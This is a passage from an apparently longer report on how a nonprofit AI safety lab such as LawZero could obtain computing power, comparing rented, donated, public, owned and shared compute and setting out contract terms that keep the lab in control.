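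### Renting with donated cash

Epoch AI is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. Its *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for its "compute budget". Nvidia's older H100 chips rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the grant would buy about 219,000 GPU-hours, or 25 chips running for a year. That would be enough for about three of the 300 small training runs that would test LawZero's safety theorem.

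A cloud company that receives cash for standard Nvidia servers can ask for little else, because the customer can get the same chips from many competitors. The main risk is the price. EconoTimes found a median advertised rate of $3.53 for H100s, so a lab that accepts list prices pays 29% more than the going rate. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius, a specialist GPU cloud, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. A fixed grant buys 17% fewer hours after a 21% rise.

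Prices for newer chips are harder to interpret. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives on-demand rates of $3.70 to $5.90 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in June and July. By 28 November the "implied" price was $9.52 and rising, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Other reports that month described unsold servers and falling rents. An implied price is probably an estimate rather than a record of what customers paid, so rents may not have doubled. But a nonprofit that budgets on a single price takes a large risk.

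A nonprofit that buys compute with donated cash depends on its donors rather than on a supplier. Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of the $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Before it takes on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. Such a rule protects the findings, but a donor can still decide not to renew a grant.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that publishes open models, shows how much influence a donor can have. Its main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation. In March 2026, GeekWire reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the fund was replacing Ai2's general annual funding with a proposal-based process and expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, had just left, and he soon joined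 Microsoft along with two leading model researchers. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund's strategy was still under development.

Farhadi left partly because he wanted to work on the largest models. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Still, a donor with no contract over compute appears to have helped push Ai2 away from training models, which most suppliers could not do even with a veto. A nonprofit can reduce this risk by asking for multi-year grants and finding a second large donor before it needs one.

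### Credits and chips as gifts

Ai2 has also received one of the largest gifts of this kind. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to give it $75 million, and Nvidia added $77 million. NSF announced that Ai2 would use the money to build fully open models for American scientists. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that a cluster of Nvidia's B300 chips came online in May 2026 and that the company Cirrascale helps run it.

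Nvidia gets no shares in Ai2, but it benefits from having a respected lab's software run on its newest chips, and from models that will lead other researchers to use the same hardware. It also gets publicity. One of the project's leaders appeared on a panel with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, days before GeekWire reported that she was leaving for Microsoft.

Ai2 already publishes everything, so the requirement to do so adds no burden. The same condition would be a much greater burden for a lab with a powerful predictor, because anyone could then run the predictor without its guardrail. LawZero could accept such a gift for small experimental models and refuse it for the predictor it cares about most.

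A gift can also determine what a lab works on. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn NeuralGCM, Google's weather model, into an open tool for projecting climate change. Ai2 says Google's researchers will also provide technical support. The project is useful to the public, and Ai2 already did climate research, but Google chose the starting model, and its credits presumably pay only for Google's cloud. If a lab accepts several such gifts, its staff can end up working on problems that donors picked.

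A nonprofit's nationality may also affect what compute it can get. Nvidia has committed $1 billion over five years to US science (Constantin, 2026), so a lab in Montreal would probably need an American partner to benefit.

### How public supercomputers work

Governments have long built supercomputers for scientists who could never afford their own. Details differ, but access usually works like this:

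1. The lab applies with a description of its project and the number of GPU-hours it needs.
2. Reviewers compare the application with others and award some or all of those hours, usually with an end date.
3. The lab submits jobs to a queue, where scheduling software decides which job runs next.
4. Each job stops when it reaches a time limit, so the software has to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model in its current state) and continue in a later job.

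The best evidence that this can work for a large model is Apertus, an open language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe the training from the centre's side in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours to train, on up to 4,096 chips at once. At October's H100 price, those GPU-hours would have cost about $16 million. EPFL's *Apertus* gives a total of over 10 million GPU-hours for this and related models.

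The speed that Coles and colleagues measured makes it possible to estimate the size of the run. Each chip processed about 723 tokens a second. At six operations per weight for each token, that gives

6 × 70 billion × 723 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second

6 million hours × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations

A public machine therefore supplied about two-thirds of the computing LawZero would need to train a 10²⁵-operation predictor from scratch. But the measured speed was a quarter below the speed assumed in the main estimate of what LawZero's grant could buy, so the grant may buy less computing than estimated.

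The project got its machine time for free, but using the machine was difficult. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, and at first training speed varied widely from run to run. A fault in the operating system kept crashing machines. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling. At times other priorities, such as work for an annual supercomputing prize, took up most of the machine. Coles and colleagues estimate that the core of the project lasted about eight months.

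Crashes at this scale are expensive, but a lab can afford them if it saves often. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes on 4,096 chips with 16.8 million tokens per step. A crash could therefore destroy at most about 1,600 GPU-hours of work, worth about $4,400.

Apertus also had advantages that an outside nonprofit would lack. The universities and the centre belong to the same Swiss federal system, and engineers from CSCS, Nvidia and the machine's manufacturer, HPE, worked on the problems for months. The centre moved extra chips to the project so it could meet its release deadline, while an applicant with an ordinary allocation would probably have waited in the queue.

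### How much public compute there is

The American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024. It combines government supercomputers with gifts from companies. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, list Microsoft and Nvidia among its donors and estimate its capacity at about 5,000 H100s. Over a full year, those chips could provide

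5,000 × 8,760 ≈ 44 million GPU-hours

Apertus alone would have used 14% of the GPU-hours that NAIRR, at its 2025 size, could offer all its users in a year. LawZero's grant from Canada and Germany could buy about 60 million GPU-hours, more than NAIRR's total for that year.

NSF says NAIRR has supported over 800 projects. If its capacity had stayed the same from the start until September 2026, an even split would have given each project about 145,000 GPU-hours, enough for two of LawZero's small runs. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a monthly allocation cycle, so applicants don't have to wait for a yearly competition. NAIRR could be excellent for a lab with a few well-defined experiments, but no lab could plan a large predictor around it.

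Corporate donations make NAIRR less of an alternative to the big suppliers than it looks. A researcher who wins an allocation may receive credits for Microsoft's cloud, and would then still have to adapt their software to a commercial provider.

Europe offers more through EuroHPC, the joint programme that runs the European Union's shared supercomputers and has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers use its machines free of charge, and companies can apply if they commit to publishing the results. Under the AI Factories initiative, launched in late 2024, the EU planned 15 centres by 2026 and nine new supercomputers, enough to triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. Nagar and Eaves doubt that this will close Europe's gap with the United States, and point out that the factories also serve start-ups and industry, which will compete with researchers for computing time.

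A requirement to publish results is less demanding than a requirement to publish the model. If the access rules allow it, a lab could describe its training method and test scores in a paper and keep the weights private. A planned Berlin office might help LawZero qualify for access, but LawZero would need to settle the publication terms before putting any weights on the machine.

Demand for public compute can quickly strain supply, as in Britain. The country's AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an official evaluation, which found that 43 universities had run 414 projects and that capacity had been sufficient. But the evaluators already saw demand putting pressure on that capacity, partly because the government had begun to allocate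 time through a venture fund for start-ups. The machines are also ageing. In one year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

The government has promised to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030. Salmon describes a separate study that forecasts about thirtyfold growth in British demand for AI compute by 2031. That figure is shaky because the study's survey over-represents people who already use national facilities, but it suggests that researchers could still face waits after a large increase in public capacity.

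### Is public compute free of control?

A public supercomputing centre doesn't sell products that compete with those of the labs it hosts, and it normally takes no shares or revenue from them. This avoids several of the problems OpenAI had with Microsoft. But a state still has at least three ways to influence a lab, one of them stronger than any a cloud company has.

A government funder can set conditions on the work. NSF presented its award to Ai2 as part of the White House's AI Action Plan and spoke of American "global AI dominance". Ai2 can still do good science with the award, and nothing suggests that officials have interfered with its research. But a lab whose findings reflected badly on the plan might find it harder to justify its next application.

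A government can also favour its own citizens and companies. Sovereign AI, the British government's venture fund, invests in start-ups and gives them access to compute. This is close to a compute-for-equity deal with a government in the supplier's place. A nonprofit has no shares to offer such a fund, so when computing time is scarce it may lose out to companies in which the state has a financial interest.

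Finally, a state could ask for the model itself. A predictor that gave honest probabilities on any question would interest an intelligence agency. The agency could ask it how a rival government will react to a threat, or whether some software has an exploitable flaw. None of the programmes described here is known to have demanded a model's weights, but that is weak reassurance because Scientist AI doesn't yet exist in a powerful form.

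Unlike a commercial supplier, a state can change the law. A cloud company that wants more than its contract allows has to persuade the lab or threaten to leave. A government may be able to compel disclosure on national security grounds whether or not it funded the lab, so refusing public money doesn't remove this risk. Accepting the money adds some pressure, because a lab that expects to seek renewal of its grant will find a polite request hard to refuse. Training on a state-owned machine adds further risk, since the operator of a building can attack even encrypted hardware inside it.

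A lab can at least avoid giving one government all of these powers. It could take money from one country, train in another and keep its encryption keys in a third. It could also let a government agency test the predictor behind its guardrail without giving the agency a copy, which would satisfy a legitimate interest in safety.

Elections can also delay public compute. Britain's Labour government and its Conservative predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had allocated the money for a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour shelved the project after taking office in 2024 and revived it the following year. A lab that had built its research plan around the machine would have lost that year.

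The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), and NSF did not make the programme permanent until September. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the operations centre. That money pays for coordination and support, while the computers depend on other budgets and on continued contributions from companies. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 even as the White House promised more for AI. AI research has government support for now, but a lab that trains a model for several years needs that support to continue throughout.

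### Commercial capacity with a state guarantee

A government can also help labs buy compute from private companies. In its budget of November 2026, Canada promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of "sovereign" compute. According to Josh Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, the pledge addresses a problem with financing data centres. Banks won't lend to a company that wants to build one unless customers commit to large purchases, so the company prefers an established foreign customer to a young Canadian one that might fail before the contract ends.

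The government plans to use offtake agreements, in which a buyer promises in advance to purchase a certain amount of capacity, and backstops, in which the government promises to cover the purchase if the buyer can't. Officials appear to be planning to pool several small buyers and guarantee their combined order, though the details were still being worked out in November.

The pledge is large for Canada, which had 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity at the time, and it would be more than enough for a nonprofit. LawZero could afford to run 2,300 GPUs for three years. If each needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would draw under five megawatts, less than 1% of the pledge.

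A guarantee might lower the price and get a small lab to the front of the queue, but the lab would still pay rent, probably under a long contract. It would have to satisfy both the data centre company that collects the rent and the government that decides who qualifies. The promise refers to "companies", and whether a nonprofit counts may depend on rules that officials haven't written yet. The guarantee also wouldn't help soon if the capacity has to come from data centres that haven't been built. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, a Canadian start-up, told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price".

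### When buying beats renting

A supplier can't raise the rent on a lab that owns its chips, but the lab pays for them whether it uses them or not. Whether to buy or rent therefore depends mainly on how much of the time the lab can keep the chips in use.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides the hourly cost of an owned GPU into loss of value, power and maintenance. A training cluster also needs staff, storage and fast connections between machines. Including those,

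cost per hour used = (purchase − resale + years × annual costs) / (GPUs × 8,760 × years × use rate)

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a system of eight B300s at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or $2.89 per GPU-hour if the GPUs run continuously.

A lab that buys 32 such systems gets 256 GPUs. This estimate assumes that $800,000 of each system's cost is the purchase price and the rest is spread over five years. It also includes $4 million for storage and networking, and five engineers at $150,000 a year each. The lab would pay $29.6 million at the start, almost as much as all the donations LawZero launched with, and then about $2.1 million a year. Over five years, the total is $40.2 million for 11.2 million available GPU-hours, or $3.58 an hour if every hour is used.

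Buying costs less than renting when the fraction of hours the chips are in use is higher than the hourly cost of owning them at full use divided by the hourly rent. Adding the B300's 14% premium over the B200 in November to the B200's summer rental range gives a B300 rent of about $4.20 to $6.70 an hour. The implied B300 rent at the end of November was $10.85 an hour.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Chips last five years, then worthless | Sold after three years for 30% of their price | Worthless after three years |
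|---|---|---|---|
| $4.20 | 85% | 96% | Buying never wins |
| $6.70 | 53% | 60% | 80% |
| $10.85 | 33% | 37% | 49% |

If renting costs $6.70 an hour, buying chips is cheaper for a lab that uses them more than about half the time, as long as they stay useful for five years. If better chips make them worthless after three years, the lab has to use them 80% of the time to save money by buying. Loss of value affects the result far more than electricity or salaries do. The calculation leaves out the interest the lab could have earned on the money. At 5% a year, that interest would add roughly 33 cents an hour to the five-year cost and raise the middle figure in the five-year column from 53% to 58%.

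Small clusters do worse because they still need engineers. In the example, staff cost 33 cents per available GPU-hour. Having two engineers look after only 16 GPUs would raise that to $2.14, which could wipe out the saving.

These break-even rates apply to on-demand rental, where a lab pays only for the hours it uses. A lab that reserves servers for several years also pays for idle time, so it should compare the reserved price directly with $3.58. It should also weigh the freedom to leave when the contract ends against the value of owning the machines.

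Many labs can fill the gaps between large training runs with experiments. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up as much as 82% of the effort of training a model, and most of it can wait for an idle machine. LawZero's 300 small runs would fit well into these gaps.

A nonprofit that owns its cluster still depends on the chip maker for spare parts and software updates. Unless it has its own building, it also has to rent space in a data centre with enough power and cooling. The landlord can raise the rent or refuse more electricity, and its staff may have physical access to the machines. But the nonprofit can move its cluster by lorry without rewriting any code, so the landlord has less leverage than a cloud company with its own type of chip.

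### Sharing a cluster and spreading the work

Small organisations that could not keep a cluster busy alone may be able to do so by sharing one. If four nonprofits each need the 256 GPUs a fifth of the time, the cluster is in use 80% of the time, which makes it cheaper than renting at $6.70 in all three cases above. Each nonprofit would pay about $10 million over five years. Universities in New York State already share computing through a consortium called Empire AI. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme for regional hubs that combine money from states, universities, companies and philanthropists.

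The members have to agree on whose job runs first. Their demand often peaks at the same time, for example before a major conference, and whichever member hosts the machines or contributes the most money will have an advantage in a dispute. A written schedule with a guaranteed minimum for each member would help. Security is harder to agree on, because a lab with a dangerous model needs stricter rules than its partners may want to follow.

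A lab could also use many clusters at once, so that it depends little on any single supplier. This works well for running a finished model. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes how the project, which offers public access to open models, set aside over 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries to serve Apertus. If one cluster drops out, the others can take over its users' requests.

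Training a single large model this way is much harder, because the chips have to combine their results after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, that means moving about 140 gigabytes. The transfer takes 112 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, while the computation for one step took less than six seconds on Alps, so the chips would spend about 95% of their time waiting. Some methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. Sharing every 500 steps would add only about 4% to the training time, though less frequent sharing can produce a worse model. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on about a trillion tokens across three continents, using roughly a hundredth of the operations needed to train Apertus.

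LawZero's small runs avoid the problem because they are independent, so each could run at a different site without exchanging anything until the end. A nonprofit could put some on public machines, some on rented servers and some on donated credits. If it lost any one source, it would lose only a few runs. It should not spread its most capable predictor across sites this way, because each additional site adds an operator who might copy the weights.

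The table compares the sources, with the power that each gives to whoever provides it.

| Source | Scale of the example | Time to start | Main threat to supply | Power it gives the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting with donated cash | $600,000, about 219,000 H100-hours | Often days or weeks | Price rises, or a grant that ends | The cloud company can raise prices; the donor can redirect or end the research |
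| Donated credits or chips | $152 million over five years, partly from NSF | Nine months for Ai2 | No second gift | Choice of project and hardware, and sometimes a duty to publish the model |
| Public supercomputer | Over 6 million GPU-hours for the largest Apertus model | A month or more, plus preparation | Queues, other users and budget cuts | Choice of who gets time and on what terms, and physical control of the machine |
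| State-backed commercial capacity | 500 megawatts for many users | Possibly years | Unfinished rules and changes of government | The state decides who qualifies; the operator can enforce a long contract |
| Owned hardware | 256 GPUs for about $40 million over five years | Usually months | Breakdowns and newer chips | Little for the chip maker after delivery; the landlord controls space and electricity |
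| Shared cluster | $100 million for NSF's regional hubs | Months or years | Members who need it at the same time | The host and the largest contributor can shape the schedule and the rules |
| Many sites | 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters | Often days or weeks | Slow connections, if the sites train one model together | Little for any one site, but each may be able to copy the weights it holds |

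## Which contract terms would keep a nonprofit in control?

A nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI solved this problem in 2019 by creating a subsidiary that could sell them. A lab that stays a nonprofit has to offer a supplier something else, such as a licence to its technology, a promise to use no other supplier, early access to its models, publicity or a seat at its meetings.

A licence is the riskiest of these terms for the nonprofit because the supplier may still have a copy of the weights when the contract ends. Publicity is usually the least risky. The FTC staff list brand association among the benefits cloud providers got from partner labs, and a chip company can advertise its gift to a safety lab without influencing the research. The risk is greater if the lab also tests the supplier's models, since readers may distrust a favourable result.

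A nonprofit can also give a supplier regular meetings without giving up much control. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024, a spokesperson said that Microsoft would keep receiving information and that stakeholders would have regular meetings. A nonprofit could offer a supplier a quarterly briefing on its published results and future need for chips, and keep its board meetings private.

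### How charity law limits the bargain

A US charity has to serve public rather than private interests. *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), a regulation of the US tax authority (IRS), illustrates the rule with an example that looks a lot like a bad compute deal. A nonprofit teaches a company's programme under licence. The company provides the trainers and course materials, sets the tuition fees and gets any new materials for free when the licence ends. The nonprofit also promises not to do similar work for two years afterwards. The nonprofit fails this public-interest test even if the royalties it pays are reasonable.

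A cloud company that provided the chips, chose the projects and kept the models would have similar control over a lab. In the IRS's example, though, the nonprofit's president owned the company and the programme was the nonprofit's only activity, so an independent supplier would have a better defence.

The same regulation restricts exclusive licences. A scientific nonprofit that keeps control of much of its research has to make the resulting patents, copyrights and processes available to the public. Licensing one of them to a single firm meets this requirement only if there is no other practicable way to put it to public use. That might be true of a drug that no company would develop without exclusivity, but many companies could run a predictor as a guardrail. In an earlier ruling on grants for developing farm machinery, the IRS reasoned that licensing patents only to selected manufacturers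 benefits those manufacturers directly and the public only indirectly.

Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), a company that pays for a charity's research may own the resulting patents if the charity publishes the results promptly, though the charity may wait long enough for the sponsor to apply for a patent. If the charity delays further, or withholds the results to protect the sponsor's business secrets, the research no longer counts as scientific work in the public interest and is treated as an unrelated business. A contract that lets a supplier hold back a lab's paper until the supplier's product is ready would probably fail this test.

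These rules are awkward for a lab that wants to keep its weights private for safety reasons. The 1976 ruling concerned commercial secrecy, and the regulation doesn't mention model weights, so a US lab should get legal advice before relying on either.

Canada may give charities more room to keep model weights secret. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Research as a charitable activity* (2009), a charity with an educational research purpose must publish its results as soon as reasonably possible. A charity with another purpose, such as promoting health, may use its results in whatever way serves that purpose best. A charity that exists to protect the public from dangerous AI could argue that keeping the weights secret best serves its purpose.

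In Canada, a private benefit must be incidental to the charity's work, reasonable, and necessary to achieve the public benefit. The Canada Revenue Agency may revoke a charity's registration if a benefit fails any of these conditions. A supplier that learns how well its chips run a new kind of model gets an incidental benefit. But an exclusive licence would be hard to call necessary if the lab could have bought the same compute for cash.

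Not every nonprofit is a charity, however. The law firm BLG says in *Charities & Not-For-Profit* that it helped set up LawZero as a not-for-profit corporation, and in Canada such a corporation doesn't automatically become a registered charity. The Council on Foundations (2021) explains that nonprofits outside the charity system assess their own tax status, and that their income may not benefit a proprietor, member or shareholder. A cloud supplier is normally none of these, so this rule might not stop a lab from granting it a very generous licence. A lab in that position should write the charity limits into its bylaws and never admit a supplier as a member.

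### The contract, clause by clause

AWS's standard customer agreement (2026) is a good starting point because it applies to any customer who hasn't negotiated better terms. It gives AWS no rights to a customer's content beyond what it needs to provide the service, so an ordinary customer does better on ownership than OpenAI did with Microsoft. It offers much less protection against losing the service.

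| Clause | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Length and renewal | Automatic renewal at whatever price the supplier sets | One to three years, with the lab's option to renew at a capped price |
| Suspension | Immediate loss of the whole account on suspicion of a breach | Suspension of the affected machines only, with 14 days' notice except in an emergency |
| Acceptable use | Rules that the supplier alone interprets | A written list of permitted safety tests and a named contact |
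| Exclusivity | Any ban on other suppliers | A minimum spend of up to half the lab's compute budget |
| Models and outputs | A licence to the weights, or a right to train on outputs | The access needed to run the service, and free use of published results |
| Information | Access to research plans, user data or unpublished results | Billing records and a yearly forecast of chip needs |
| Custody of weights | Encryption keys that the supplier controls | The lab's own keys, and storage in named places |
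| Change of control | A supplier's veto over a merger or new legal form | Free transfer to a nonprofit with the same purpose, and a right to leave if an AI developer buys the supplier |
| Default | Weights or data as security for a debt | A claim for the unpaid money, after 60 days to pay |
| Leaving | Deletion when the contract ends | Six months' access at the old price, with technical help at cost |

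### Keeping the machines running

AWS can end the standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Training a predictor with 10²⁵ operations would occupy 2,300 GPUs for about four months, so if AWS gave notice on the first day, the run would stop with about three months left. AWS can also raise prices on 30 days' notice.

A fixed term solves both problems, but the lab keeps paying the old price if the market falls. An option to renew avoids this, though the supplier will charge for it. Suppose the option adds $1 million (5%) to a contract of $20 million a year and protects the lab from a 25% price rise at renewal, which would cost $5 million. The option is worth buying if the lab thinks such a rise is more than 20% likely.

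AWS may suspend an account immediately on notice if it reasonably decides that the customer poses a security risk, could expose AWS to liability, is in material breach or is behind on payments. The customer still owes any fees that AWS bills for the suspension period. A provider needs some power to suspend because a hacked account can harm its other customers, so a lab should try to narrow the power rather than remove it, and above all to get enough warning to save its work. The Apertus team saved a checkpoint about every 24 minutes, so an hour's notice would be enough to preserve almost all of a run, though finding thousands of connected chips to continue it would take much longer.

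Acceptable-use rules are a particular problem for safety research. ConductAtlas' *Amazon · AWS Acceptable Use Policy* quotes a term that lets AWS suspend or terminate service immediately if it decides that a customer has broken the policy. A lab may have to ask its model thousands of questions about toxins to test whether the guardrail blocks the answers. The supplier's staff who look for abuse could easily mistake this for an attempt to make a toxin. If the supplier has agreed to a list of tests in advance, its staff can check the list and call the lab before they suspend service.

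AWS may also terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which covers more than legal orders. The agreement protects a customer's data more strongly, because AWS promises not to disclose content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it. A lab should ask for the same standard for termination. Otherwise an official who disliked the lab's research might be able to interrupt it with a non-binding request.

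Any concession has to be in a signed contract that overrides the public terms. AWS's standard agreement excludes terms that a customer adds in an order or letter, and AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version. It did so on 1 June 2026, and ConductAtlas recorded another version dated 14 August, which still allows suspension for a material breach.

A minimum payment close to the lab's whole budget has nearly the same effect as exclusivity, because the lab has little money left to spend elsewhere.

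### Keeping the technology

AWS serves its ordinary customers without a licence, so a supplier that asks for one wants more than it needs to host the model. The lab should count the licence as part of what it gives up for computing power, and compare the offer with a cash contract. AWS does keep the rights to customers' suggestions about its services. This is harmless if an engineer reports a slow network, but less so if the suggestion reveals an unpublished training method.

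The lab can forecast its chip needs as a range of GPU-hours for each quarter, without naming the models or explaining what the experiments are for.

AWS lets customers choose the region where it stores their content, and promises not to move that content unless the law requires it. It also promises to tell customers about a government order unless the law forbids it, so a lab might never learn that AWS had handed over its files. If the lab holds the encryption keys, AWS can hand over only unreadable copies of stored weights.

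The lab also has to keep its own backups. AWS accepts no liability for the value of a customer's content or for the service being unavailable. For other claims, it limits damages to what the customer paid for the service involved in the previous 12 months. A lab that used donated credits may have paid nothing, so the limit could be close to zero. A lab that accepts credits should ask for a limit based on the credits' value.

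### Debts, mergers and leaving

Grant money often arrives late, and under AWS's standard terms a nonprofit lab could lose its data while waiting for it. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the customer's content for 30 days but lets the customer retrieve it only after paying every bill. If AWS ended the agreement for a breach or at a government's request, the customer has no right to retrieve it. AWS can also charge interest of 1.5% a month on late payments. On a $5 million bill left unpaid for four months, simple interest would come to $300,000, a small loss compared with losing years of research.

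The contract should let the nonprofit retrieve its data even if it hasn't paid. A supplier that fears a default can ask for three months' rent as a deposit or a guarantee from a donor, but it shouldn't get the model's weights as security. The IRS regulation requires a US charity to dedicate its assets to charitable purposes even if it closes, and a clause that gave the model to a supplier for nothing would be hard to reconcile with that.

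The standard agreement also gives AWS a small veto over a customer's legal structure. A customer can't transfer the agreement to another organisation without AWS's written consent, so a lab would need that consent to merge with another charity or move its research into a new entity. AWS can transfer the agreement to a company that buys its business without asking the customer, and then has no further obligations. A nonprofit's supplier can therefore change owners, even though nobody can buy the nonprofit itself through its shares. If the buyer develops competing models or wants weaker safety rules, the contract should let the lab leave without a penalty.

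Thirty days may be too short to move a lab's data anyway, since copying ten petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 93 days. A lab can avoid this problem by keeping a second copy of its weights and most important data elsewhere from the start. If the EU's Data Act doesn't cover its contract, the lab can still write in terms from the Act, such as the supplier's duty to help with a switch.

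### What credits are worth in cash

Suppliers usually state the value of credits at list price, which few large customers pay. If a cash buyer gets the 56% three-year discount that the FTC staff calculated from Google's prices, and the supplier charges credits at the full list price, then

cash value = *F* × (1 − *d*) = 200 × (1 − 0.56) = $88 million

where *F* is the face value of the credits in millions of dollars and *d* the discount. With the 6% discount from the industry guide to AWS, the same credits would be worth $188 million.

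The $88 million figure is too low if the supplier lets the lab spend its credits at the discounted price, because $200 million of credits then buys as much as $200 million in cash. It is also too low for a lab that needs chips for only a few weeks and would never sign a three-year contract. It is too high if another cloud is cheaper than the discounted price, or if the credits expire before the lab can use them. A lab that uses three-quarters of the credits and spends $10 million adapting its software gets only $56 million of value. The 56% discount comes from one type of server in Iowa, at prices from before January 2025, so a lab should repeat the calculation with current quotes.

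Exclusivity can cancel most of what remains. Suppose the lab also has *M* million dollars of its own to spend on compute. Without the deal, it would get the 56% discount from another supplier. With the deal, it can buy only from the donor, which in the worst case charges list price. The lab then loses as many GPU-hours on its own money as it gains from the credits when

*M* = *F* × (1 − *d*) / *d* = 200 × 0.44 / 0.56 ≈ $157 million

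LawZero's estimated compute budget of $151 million is just below that point. At a discounted price of $2.50 an hour, $200 million of exclusive credits would give it 35 million GPU-hours, but its own budget would buy 34 million fewer. A lab with no money of its own would keep all 35 million. LawZero would too if the contract fixed the price of its later purchases at the discounted rate, and any lab considering exclusivity should insist on that term.

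### Three offers compared

Imagine that a lab like LawZero gets three offers:

- A large cloud company gives it $200 million of credits over three years. The lab may use no other supplier. The company gets a permanent licence to run and modify every model trained with the credits, and access to each one 60 days before anyone else.
- A smaller GPU cloud sells it 24 million GPU-hours over three years for $60 million, on the terms in the "accept" column above.
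- A public supercomputing centre awards it 6 million GPU-hours for one year. The lab has to publish its results and apply again each year.

| | Credits | Cash contract | Public allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours in three years | 35 million | 24 million | 18 million if the centre renews twice |
| Who can stop a training run? | The supplier, and the lab can't continue elsewhere | The supplier, in an emergency or after notice, but the lab can move | The centre, through its rules, its queue or a refusal to renew |
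| Who can see the weights? | The lab and the supplier | The lab, unless the supplier tampers with its own hardware | The lab, and the centre's administrators if encryption is weak |
| Who can block a release? | The supplier can delay it by 60 days | Only the lab | Only the lab, though it has to publish its results |
| Who keeps the technology after a default? | The lab and the supplier, whose licence continues | The lab, which still owes the money | The lab, which has no rent to pay |

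The credits give the lab the most compute but the least control. Compared with the cash contract, they save the lab $60 million and provide another 11 million GPU-hours, worth about $28 million. The lab would in effect be selling a permanent licence and three years of exclusivity for $88 million. That could be a good price for a lab whose models are safe to share, but LawZero would be letting another company run the predictor without its guardrail, which extra compute would not undo.

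The lab could counter by asking for $80 million of credits with no exclusivity. It would use the credits only for small experimental models, which the supplier could use freely. The credits would be worth about $35 million in cash and would pay for roughly 200 of the 300 small training runs that would test LawZero's safety theorem. The supplier would still get publicity and evidence of how its chips perform. If it refused, the lab would learn that the supplier mainly wanted the predictor.

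The public allocation isn't quite large enough for a 10²⁵-operation predictor, which needs about 7 million GPU-hours. It would cover 86 small runs a year. If the lab has a 70% chance of renewal each year, and can't return after a refusal, it can expect about 13 million GPU-hours over three years:

6 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.7² × 6 ≈ 13.1

Together with the cash contract, that comes to 37 million, slightly more than the credits would provide. But the lab would have to find $60 million, and it might get only the first year of public time.

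Public bodies can also add conditions. The *FFDG Prime Contract* of Fermilab, a US government physics laboratory, includes a model clause that requires award recipients to get the Energy Department's approval for press releases about the work. The department may not unreasonably withhold or delay its approval. An AI lab can accept this condition for press releases but should reject it for scientific papers and safety warnings, because even a reasonable delay could matter if the lab has found a dangerous fault.

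### Limits, reserves and practice moves

A lab can reduce its dependence further by setting rules that need no supplier's agreement. For example, it could bar any supplier from providing more than half of its compute in a year. The limit should apply to the year's total because a single large training run needs thousands of connected chips in one place. Credits should count at their cash value. If a lab used credits with a cash value of $88 million and paid another supplier $60 million, the donor would account for 59% of its compute, compared with 77% if the credits were counted at face value.

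The lab also needs to know which companies each supplier depends on. Two GPU clouds may rent space in the same data centre, and one dispute with the landlord could then shut down both. Splitting orders also costs more because each supplier will give a smaller discount.

A cash reserve pays for the months between losing one supplier and settling in with another. Let *s* be the lost supplier's share of the lab's compute, *b* the monthly compute budget, *k* the extra cost of emergency capacity as a fraction of the normal price, *t* the months needed to arrange a replacement, *n* the months of notice and *P* the cost of adapting the software. Then

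reserve = *s* × *b* × *k* × (*t* − *n*) + *P*

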